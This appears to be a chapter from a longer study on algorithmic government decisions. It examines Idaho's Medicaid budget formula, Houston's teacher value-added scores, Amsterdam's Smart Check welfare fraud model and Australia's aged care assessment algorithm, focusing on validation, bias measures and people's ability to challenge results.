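The secrecy had little to do with statistics, since an agency can hide a rule engine just as easily, but the problems after the disclosure had more to do with them. Anybody could now recompute K.C.'s budget to the cent, but nobody could tell from the spreadsheet whether $3,190.68 was a sensible number. Eppink asked officials to explain the individual cuts, and each referred him to a colleague, until he was sent back to someone he had already asked. His side eventually spent more than $40,000 on a statistician, a specialist in Medicaid budgets and an expert on developmental disability.

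### How 3,512 records became 733

The department had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong and another 643 because the Medicaid number matched nobody in its systems. It also removed records with missing or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The analyst loaded the remaining 998 records into the software, which could use only 733 of them. The department did not find out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the rest lacked crucial answers from the assessment.

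So the formula rested on about 21 per cent of the original records. (Winmill put the discarded share at 66 per cent, which does not fit his own counts.) The department argued that the final sample was still statistically significant. A sample of 733 records can be plenty for a regression if the missing records resemble the rest, but here they probably didn't. The analyst found that the region around Caldwell had substantially too few records, which he attributed to a change of database there. Winmill added that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones in the remaining records.

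The inputs had problems too. According to Eppink, department staff had brainstormed the questions on one of the two assessments and never validated them. Assessors copied scores from the other assessment by hand through several worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

Eppink said in an interview with Stanley (2017), *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that the experts had also found fundamental flaws in the formula's structure. He gave no details, and the state's analyst disagreed with the plaintiffs' expert about how to correct the formula. The evidence about the data is much stronger because most of it came from the department's own staff.

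The department knew that it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people's budgets were too small. A manager testified that the department had always intended to run regular tests, but that lawyers had advised it to stop during the litigation.

### A formula that is right on average

The department's staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of people an inadequate budget. The department pointed out in its defence that the average participant spent less than their budget allowed. Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics". A small example shows why both sides could be right.

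Suppose ten people give identical answers on the assessment. Nine of them need care that costs $27,000 a year. The tenth has seizures at night and needs someone awake in the house, which the form has no box for, and her care costs $57,000. The usual kind of regression minimizes squared errors, which for people with identical answers means predicting their average, $30,000.

| | Care needed | Budget | Difference |
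|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine | $27,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 too much |
| The tenth person | $57,000 | $30,000 | $27,000 too little |
| All ten together | $300,000 | $300,000 | None |

The budgets add up to exactly the right total, and nine people out of ten have more money than they need. The tenth has too little and may end up in an institution, which the programme exists to prevent. Fitting the formula to more records would not help her, because a million people with the same mixture of needs would produce the same average. Adding a question about night-time care would help her, but the form would still leave out a need that somebody else has.

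Hand-written rules can have this effect too. The heating supplement in Mrs Doyle's case paid the same maximum for a draughty house as for a warm one, but Parliament had chosen that flat rate, so a person with a draughty house got what the law promised. Idaho had promised support suited to each person and then used a formula that could not distinguish the tenth person from the other nine.

### What the Idaho court decided

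Winmill held in March 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He looked at how the formula had been performing and whether anyone had checked it, rather than asking which provision each dollar value restated.

Before the department abolished human review of the budgets, reviewers had increased 62 per cent of those they reconsidered. People who were short of money were presumably the most likely to seek a review, so the figure does not show that 62 per cent of all budgets were too low. It does suggest that officials who looked at a person's circumstances often disagreed with the amount the spreadsheet produced.

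Winmill said he was not requiring perfection. Since some errors were inevitable, he put a lot of weight on whether people could get them corrected, and they mostly could not. A manager could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the department had defined. Managers gave no reasons when they refused. Hearing officers could send a case back but could not change a budget themselves. The department also kept the booklet containing the assessor's scores out of hearings because the booklet's publisher claimed copyright and confidentiality.

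He ordered the department to draw up plans to improve the formula and test it regularly, define "health and safety", let people use the relevant scores at hearings, and find a competent helper for everyone who appealed. He left the two sides to agree on how to repair the formula. He did not decide whether the cuts put any particular plaintiff at serious risk of ending up in an institution. He rejected the argument that having budgets at all was discriminatory on its face.

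### How Houston scored its teachers

From 2011 the Houston school district used a fitted formula to judge its teachers. It bought "value-added" scores from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress on standardised tests. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), by Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, outlines the method. The software compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the figure might be off by chance. A result below −2 earned the lowest of five ratings, "well below", and a result of 2 or more earned the highest.

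Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It never came close to that goal, though 20 to 25 per cent of those teachers left in each of the three years to 2014.

Chance alone would put some ordinary teachers in the bottom group. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 23 in every thousand teachers whose pupils really progress at the state average would score below −2 in a given year and get the lowest rating, even if SAS had made no mistakes. The plaintiffs' expert also pointed out that there is no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, although the two scores get different ratings.

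Houston teachers could not check their scores for mistakes. SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which could not reproduce the scores and did not verify them or pay anyone else to. Each teacher received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils who counted towards the score. The district conceded that no teacher could recompute a score from this, and the plaintiffs' expert could not either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

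### How one correction could change other scores

The district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, even if it found a mistake. To correct one score, SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district and charge for it again, and the rerun might change everyone else's reports.

An example with four teachers, each scored against the group's average, shows how that could happen. The first run gives Teacher D 5 points of progress instead of the correct 9 because the file left out some of her best pupils.

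| Teacher | Progress, first run | Score | Progress, corrected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +3 | 12 | +2 |
| B | 10 | +1 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| D | 5 | −4 | 9 | −1 |
| Average | 9 | | 10 | |

Teacher C has dropped from average to below average, although nothing about C's pupils has changed. With a whole state in the comparison, one correction would usually change the other scores only slightly. But the scores had two decimal places, and a slight change can move a teacher close to a cut-off into a different category. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility", because a teacher who wanted to verify her own score would need the data behind everyone else's.

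Correcting Daniel's earnings in the Robodebt example would not have changed anyone else's debt. Houston's scores were different because they rated teachers against each other. Explicit rules can also do this, for instance when they rank officers for promotion. Idaho's formula was fitted to data, but correcting one person's assessment changed only that person's budget, at least until the department refitted the formula.

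### What the Houston court decided

Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. Smith thought the teachers were in a similar position. The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy of using secret scores for employment decisions.

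The district had asked the judge to dismiss the case without a trial, and he refused to dismiss the claim about fair procedure. This was not a final judgment, and the two sides settled that October, before any trial. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district agreed to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

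The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores were a bad measure of teaching. They said the scores were volatile and biased against some teachers, such as those who taught English-language learners or high achievers (Education Week, 2017). But the Constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and the goal of having effective teachers. One of the plaintiffs' experts had accepted that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith found this sufficient, writing that governments may use "blunt tools".

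### Legal correctness and statistical validity

In a footnote, Smith distinguished whether a score is accurate from whether it measures good teaching. He counted a score as accurate if working software had applied the vendor's formula to the right data. A district could publish all the code and let each teacher recompute her score, and the scores might still not measure good teaching.

For a rule engine, lawful encoding depends on whether each rule matches the statute. A reviewer of a fitted formula has to check whether it is valid for this use and this person. In Idaho, that includes whether past spending is a fair measure of need, whether the 733 records represent the people who now depend on the programme, and how large the error in the budget might be for someone with K.C.'s disabilities. The reviewer cannot answer these questions from the Act. The answers are matters of degree and go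 out of date, and finding them requires data that the agency usually controls.

Someone still has to establish that the law permits a formula and decide how much error the law tolerates. The two judges differed on how much error is acceptable. Winmill treated unreliability as a breach of due process in itself, while Smith let a disputed measure stand and objected to the secrecy around it. The facts explain some of the difference, since Idaho's own staff admitted that the formula failed hundreds of people, whereas the experts in Houston disagreed about how good the scores were. Both are trial court rulings, so other courts need not follow them.

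### Whether disclosure is enough

The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that existing administrative law can accommodate learned models. According to Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), they set out conditions under which such models can be compatible with an agency's duty to give reasons and with judicial review. On this view, the agency has to disclose what it designed the model to achieve, what data it used, and how it validated the results, but it does not have to trace each result through the model's workings.

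This position has considerable merit, because agencies rarely validate the judgment of human officials at all. For example, nobody could explain why some of Australia's veterans' offices accepted more claims than others. A formula with a published error rate at least gives critics something definite to challenge, and they can check whether the errors fall mainly on particular groups. The conditions are also stricter than they may sound. Idaho would have had to publish that it had used 733 of 3,512 records and had never checked how many people were underfunded. Houston could not have complied, because it did not have the code. Both agencies would have failed Coglianese and Lehr's test, so neither case counts against their position.

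The tenth person in the example is a harder problem for them. Even if Idaho had used perfect data, published everything and shown that the formula gave 90 per cent of people enough, she would still be $27,000 short, and she would learn from the validation report only that this doesn't happen to most people.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenging the Machine* that a probabilistic tool produces a certain share of errors even when everyone does everything perfectly. They therefore want agencies to explain in their notices how they reached a decision and what a person would have to show to overturn it. They also want agencies to keep each version of a model, with its fitted numbers, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges a decision. If a system turns out to be too hard to contest, they think the agency should be able to stop using it. They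 still think that learned models, if carefully designed, could make decisions easier to challenge than they are now.

For models that cannot explain each decision, Abiri suggests a compromise consisting of published principles for the whole system, a short letter of reasons in serious cases, and a dependable review. Idaho's formula did not need this compromise, since it could itemise a budget to the cent, but K.C. could not have argued with a line of arithmetic like "your age: minus $3,190.68". European courts have since had to decide what counts as a proper explanation of a score. The woman with seizures has a simpler need, which is to tell someone with the power to raise her budget that the form has no box for what happens at night.

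The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because validation helps an agency decide whether to use a formula at all, and an individual hearing is for people whose cases the formula gets wrong. Winmill ordered Idaho to work on both validation and hearings.

### Idaho's attempts to replace the formula

Under a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the department promised to build a new formula. It chose a different assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale, after a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three options. Eppink told the Senate that, according to early figures for one group of people, the new budgets could meet the needs of 23 per cent only "somewhat" and of another 23 per cent "not at all".

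The plan collapsed over secrecy before anyone could find out how well the formula worked. The publisher refused to let people in the programme see the manual that assessors follow, which it sold on its website for $130. According to Eppink, the publisher pulled out of its work with Idaho in spring 2023, while the two sides were waiting for a court ruling on the refusal. That August the court ruled that basing budgets on the assessment while hiding the manual "defies logic", according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

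In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in civil contempt for missing a deadline of June 2022. The ruling did not test the validity of any formula. He accepted that the department had made serious efforts and had not foreseen the trouble over the manual, but faulted it for postponing the launch without asking him. He ordered it to pay a year of the plaintiffs' monitoring costs. He refused their request to let each person's approved care plan set their budget in the meantime, because he thought the change would further delay the new formula. After more than thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise such settlements.

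The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare was "back to square one" in January 2026, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). Until the department has a new formula, people keep the highest budget they have received since 1 July 2011, as it tells them in *About the KW Lawsuit*.

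## Testing a learned model before use: Amsterdam's welfare fraud trial

Amsterdam tried to test its model before using it, unlike Idaho, where Judge Winmill ordered testing only after the state's formula had cut people's care budgets. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a learned model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Officials measured how often it wrongly flagged different groups, tried to correct the differences, and dropped the model in November 2023 after a short trial on real applicants.

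The city also gave outsiders unusual access. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints MIT Technology Review's article. The reporters had to place some trust in the officials, but the totals largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports.

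### What Smart Check predicted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, send fewer people to the investigators, and be right about a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

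The model estimated whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This was a prediction of what an investigator would conclude, not a condition for receiving welfare, so a lawyer had no legal provision to check it against.

Analysts fitted the model to about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from the characteristics, so staff can see which ones raised a score. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third decided the application, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*,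 an entry in the Dutch government's public catalogue.

The training records had two weaknesses. Caseworkers' judgments about what deserved investigation were partly subjective, and the model would learn any bias against a group in those judgments. The records also contained far too many suspicious cases. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

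### Outside reviews and the clients' council

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also assessed the project's impact on privacy and human rights, as some laws now require.

In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, advised the city to stop the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and objected to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other characteristics but continued.

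The council also called the model disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. For example, among 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. A model that caught 20 of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other 970 would flag about 69 people, 49 of whom had committed no fraud. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, so more of its investigations would have been justified, but it would still have investigated many people whose applications were correct.

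### Three measures of a wrong flag

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the people it flagged, without consequences for those people. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

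These comparisons depend on how errors are measured. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, defines the false positive rate as the number of false positives divided by the number of actual negatives. In Amsterdam, that is the share of people with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged. The city instead divided the false positives by everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, because the city could calculate it by investigating only the people it had flagged. Another option is to measure the share of flags that were wrong.

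The first two columns below convert Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the original model into people. The last column imagines a correction.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Not Dutch | Not Dutch, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation | 470 | 597 | 597 |
| Did not need investigation | 530 | 403 | 403 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 | 369 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 | 104 |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 14% | 18% | 10% |
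| Wrong flags as a share of those who did not need investigation (false positive rate) | 26% | 44% | 26% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 40% | 33% | 28% |

The original model was worse for people without Dutch nationality on both the city's measure and the false positive rate. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so Dutch applicants also had grounds to complain.

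Suppose the city adjusts the model so that, in both groups, it flags 26 per cent of the people who do not need investigation and 44 per cent of those who do. The false positive rates are then equal, but the gap in the last row grows from 7 percentage points to 12, and Dutch applicants now do worse on the city's own measure too.

The cause is that the two groups have different shares of people who need investigation. Call that share p, the false positive rate F, and the proportion of problem applications that the model catches T. The share of flags that are wrong is then

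(1 − p)F / ((1 − p)F + pT)

If F and T are the same for both groups but p differs, the results must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. But a model that makes any false positives cannot close all three gaps while p differs. The value of p comes from the city's own judgments about who needed investigation, so prejudice in those judgments would distort the whole table.

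The city's measure also has a weakness, because the model could meet it and still wrongly flag a larger share of non-Dutch people. If wrong flags among people without Dutch nationality had fallen from 177 to 137, the same number as for Dutch people, the model would have met the measure. It would still have flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch people who did not need investigation, against 26 per cent of the Dutch ones.

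### Correcting the model by reweighting its records

The developers tried to remove the bias against migrants by making some training records count for more than others. Suppose 24 of 40 files on people with non-Western nationalities are labelled "investigation-worthy", as are 24 of 60 files on people with Western ones. The analyst counts each labelled non-Western file as 0.8 and each labelled Western file as 1.2, and adjusts the unlabelled files in the opposite direction. Labelled files then make up 48 per cent of each group's weighted total. Nationality is still not an input to the model, but the model learns less from traits that had been associated with it.

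The correction worked on the old applications, making the city's measure almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that an average improvement for migrants could hide unfairness to a smaller group, such as migrant women. Lighthouse Reports found a similar side effect for full-time parents. The original model had a higher false positive rate for them than for other people, and reweighting widened the gap. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

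Officials had also applied the same test to their caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, so the existing process was biased too, mostly against different people than the model was.

### What happened in the live trial

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

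The model flagged too many people, probably because its cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. It had learned from files in which over half the cases were suspicious. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The trial was also small for this purpose. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 122 women and 100 men. That is 22 per cent more women than men, but a model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in nine. The city's research website calls the bias analysis inconclusive, which is compatible with the reporters' finding that the errors in this trial fell more heavily on women and Dutch people.

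The two accounts of accuracy are harder to reconcile. The website says the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because it gives a plausible reason for the extra flags and uses totals supplied by the city. But it also says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the trial, which would have ruled out a direct comparison on the same applications, whereas the magazine article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

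Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. But he said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project that November, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

The public register now lists Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still includes two claims from before the trial: that the model treats most groups more equally than caseworkers do, and that it assesses applications better.

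### How outsiders tested Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored people on welfare for their risk of fraud, according to the website *rotterdam risk score*. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the local auditor Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned about possible bias, but outsiders could not test the model in detail until reporters obtained it. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes the reporters' two-year pursuit of the training data, the model file and the code.

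The reporters then tested which combinations of traits raised the score. According to the summary by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), foreign mothers with money problems were among the people most likely to get a high score, and the likelihood was greater if they were young and spoke little Dutch. The reporters published these results in 2023. The city could have run a similar test itself at any time in the previous six years.

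Outsiders also exposed a more basic fault in the welfare fraud program used by Nissewaard, a nearby municipality. According to a government reply to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the research institute TNO found that the program gave different results from the same input. Nissewaard stopped using it.

### Whether Amsterdam's safeguards worked

Amsterdam did well compared with Rotterdam. It found serious problems within months, after the model had screened about 1,600 applications, and stopped the trial. Even cities with a policy on algorithms do not always follow through in this way. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), a summary of an audit, says that officials there mostly did not follow up on the risks or monitor them.

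De Zwart said Amsterdam had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". In his view, nobody can predict a citizen's behaviour from data about past behaviour, and no technical adjustment will change that.

One failed trial cannot prove him right, because the cut-off was poorly chosen and the training records did not resemble ordinary applications, and the city could have worked on both. The city's own figures also suggested that its caseworkers discriminated. The city's executive agreed with its auditors that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in algorithmic ones, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter written the month before the project ended. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, complained that going back to the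 caseworkers was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

So the testing was useful for deciding whether to stop the project, but less useful for deciding whether to start it. The Participation Council had objected that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that processing personal data this way was disproportionate when so few applications were irregular. Spreading the needless investigations evenly would not have answered either objection. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought that politicians should have debated what kinds of profiling are justified. They heard about the project only after years of development, in the month the trial was due to begin.

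De Zwart suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare and have not applied. Amsterdam has since moved a little in that direction. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city began using a tool in July 2025 that identifies qualifying requests for tax relief, and an employee makes the final decision. Someone the tool overlooks may wait longer for help, but no investigator visits their home.

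### What group results can and cannot show

Analysts found the bias in Smart Check only when they counted the results for many people. A rule trace would not have revealed it, because the model had no field for nationality, and the items in a flagged person's score, such as assets and addresses, would have looked harmless one by one.

Agencies can test rule engines this way too, and Weerts says most of her findings apply to hand-written rules. If Centrelink had counted how many Robodebt debts shrank or disappeared when people produced payslips, it would have had strong evidence that averaging did not work. Nobody could have learned from the count which section of the Act the scheme broke, so such testing cannot replace a legal check where there is a rule to check.

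A disparity between groups does not settle the legal question of discrimination either. Weerts explains that under Dutch law, a neutral practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. A court has to weigh these conditions in context. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she said that people can really establish discrimination only after it has happened. A live trial therefore exposes some applicants to the harm it is meant to detect.

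Guidance for Dutch officials now relies partly on such testing. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that in October 2024 the privacy regulator set out five conditions under which agencies could use risk profiling without a specific law. Agencies must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway. Çapkurt disputes parts of this advice and argues that European human rights law imposes further requirements.

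An agency that offers test results in place of checkable rules should also keep the records needed to reproduce them. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for the reporters, it could not recreate its original split of the files into training and test data. Some figures for the corrected model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions stayed substantially the same.

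Even perfect group figures would not settle one person's case. Suppose the original model flags a Dutch woman. About 40 per cent of such flags are wrong, but that figure doesn't show whether hers is. The model could itemise her score, much as Idaho's spreadsheet itemised a budget, and she could correct the number of addresses on her file if it was wrong. If she really has moved three times, she has nothing to correct, however good her reasons for moving. Her best hope is that the employee who checks the flag looks at her file and disagrees with the flag. Otherwise the investigators may read her bank statements and delay her benefit, and if they find nothing, she may have no refusal to challenge.

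## When a reviewer cannot change the result: Australian aged care and disability funding

In Amsterdam, an employee could look at a flagged application and disagree with the model. In Australia, an algorithm has set the funding level for older people's home care since 1 November 2025, and the assessor who interviews the person can no longer change it. Anyone who thinks the level is wrong can ask for an internal review, but the reviewer does not seem able to change it either.

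### How an assessor's answers become a funding level

Support at Home is the federal programme that pays for help such as nursing, cleaning and showering so that older people can stay in their own homes. It has eight ongoing funding levels. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. The tool includes 11 clinically validated tests, and the assessor uses those that apply. Officials told a Senate inquiry that an assessment could take three hours for someone with complex needs, and that about 24 per cent of assessments were done by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

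An algorithm with three layers then turns the answers into a level. *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, outlines the layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their needs are already met. The third adds "compounding factors", complications that make someone's situation harder than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

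A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the layers could fit together. Mr Novak is 84. He needs help to wash, dress and walk outside, and his wife provides much of it. The first two layers therefore put him in either Level 3 or Level 4, and the third uses a formula to choose between them:

score = 0.8 × (falls in the past year) + 0.5 × (errors on a memory test) + 0.6 × (1 if incontinent, otherwise 0)

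A score of 3 or more means Level 4. The assessor records one fall, three memory errors and incontinence, which gives 0.8 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.9, so Mr Novak gets Level 3.

### Written rules and fitted equations

The tool is a rule engine with a fitted formula attached, so calling it rule-based is only partly right. In October 2025 an official explained in an internal email that the Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, spell out the tool's first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. A regression is a fitted formula, like the one Idaho used. The department insists that the tool is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025), a news site about aged care. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* also calls it a "rules-based algorithm".

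Even the published layers may be partly derived from data. The department has said that it built the whole algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments it collected in a three-month trial in 2023. If an analyst found a cut-off in those records and the government put it in the Rules, the cut-off became law, but a lawyer reading the Rules would still not know why it was set at that point.

The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) had a section on the meaning of compounding factors for home support, but nobody can work out how much each factor adds without the equations. The official who wrote the email thought independent experts could examine the algorithm, because "it is not a black box model". A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman said it would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The official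 was referring to the type of model, and the Ombudsman to the department's lack of openness. A regression is easy to inspect once you have the equations, but for most of that year the department had not released them. It published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

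The consultants Taylor Fry, who reviewed the trial data but not the model, found that fewer than 3 per cent of participants had taken the tests for incontinence or depression. This was probably because most people did not need them, but any weight based on one of those tests would rest on at most 660 people, fewer than Idaho used. Taylor Fry judged the data mainly as a basis for a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. They advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected funding. Their review did not cover whether it could replace the human decision-maker.

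Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts used assessment answers to estimate how much support people would need. If the department fitted its equations to those estimates, it avoided Idaho's mistake of treating past spending as a measure of need. But experts can disagree, and according to Open Forum there are no studies of how well such assessments predict the services people use.

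### What the reviewer can change

Assessors could override the tool's result in early trials, and a guide from May 2025 still let them adjust results. Officials told the Senate that the government had decided, while preparing the 2024–25 budget, to remove the override. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, the department issued a manual that lets assessors override the result only to recommend short-term help or residential care. They must accept the tool's level for ongoing home support. The software still has an override function, which prompts assessors for a reason, and the department said it would monitor how assessment organisations used it.

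The restriction comes more from the law than from the software. Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, an official called an assessment delegate decides the level but must follow the Rules. In the department's view, section 81-10 of the Rules "does not allow for an ongoing classification different to the IAT Outcome".

A person has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the federal parliament, wrote in the policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that reviewers cannot make the decision again themselves, that they can only reassess the person and put the new information into the tool, and that a review can take up to 90 days. Chaney relied on press reports, but the department's own reading of the Rules supports them. If section 81-10 gives the first official no choice of level, it presumably gives none to a reviewer who applies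 the same section.

For Mr Novak, the outcome would depend on what had gone wrong:

| Problem with the result | Effect of a new assessment |
|---|---|
| The assessor missed a second fall | The score rises to 3.7 and he gets Level 4 |
| His wife has an operation next month and will not be able to help him | None, until an answer on the form changes |
| The formula gives too little weight to incontinence | None |
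| The assessor entered everything correctly but thinks he needs Level 5 | None |

The assessor could describe the operation in a free-text field. Officials told the Senate that these fields help the assessor write a support plan, but that the algorithm does not use them. An assessor who wanted to get Mr Novak more money would have to alter his answers, as eligibility workers in Colorado did. Nobody has shown that Australian assessors do this, but they have an incentive to.

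Little of this depends on the third layer being a fitted formula. If the Rules had contained a simple table written by hand and required officials to follow it, a reviewer would have been equally unable to change the result.

### What the review figures show

By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests for internal review. It had finalised 181, of which 24 led to a different decision. Later figures from the Aged Care Guide show 92 decisions affirmed and 132 varied or set aside. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. In these later figures, about 59 per cent of the reviews that reached a ruling on the decision changed it.

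As with Idaho's reviews, that is not an error rate for all cases, and some requests may have concerned decisions other than the funding level. But if reviewers cannot overrule the algorithm, most changes of level must have come from different answers. The first assessor made mistakes, the person's condition changed, or two assessors saw the same person differently.

The high rate of withdrawals is harder to interpret. Some people may have accepted an explanation or obtained a new assessment another way, and others may have been too ill to continue.

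### The case for consistency

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the inquiry that "the old system wasn't working". It had given assessors so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs got very different amounts, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 the top level made up about 20 to 25 per cent of approved packages, but as much as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. People had also built up $4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had more than they needed.

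The variation between jurisdictions is a serious problem, and need alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The variation resembles that between Australia's veterans' offices in the 1990s. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may leave funds unspent when they cannot find a care provider.

But an algorithm can only be consistent about the answers it receives. Two assessors who score Mr Novak's memory differently may still give him different levels, and the review figures suggest that this happens fairly often. The algorithm can also treat similar people alike but incorrectly, since a formula that undervalues incontinence will do so for everyone.

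### Complaints and the Ombudsman's findings

Many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse received a lower level of support, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) reports that several features of the programme, including flaws in the tool, long waits and rising prices, were "all too often accelerating decline". Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt. Both lacked human control, but Robodebt's averaging contradicted the statute, whereas the aged care Rules require officials to accept the algorithm's answer.

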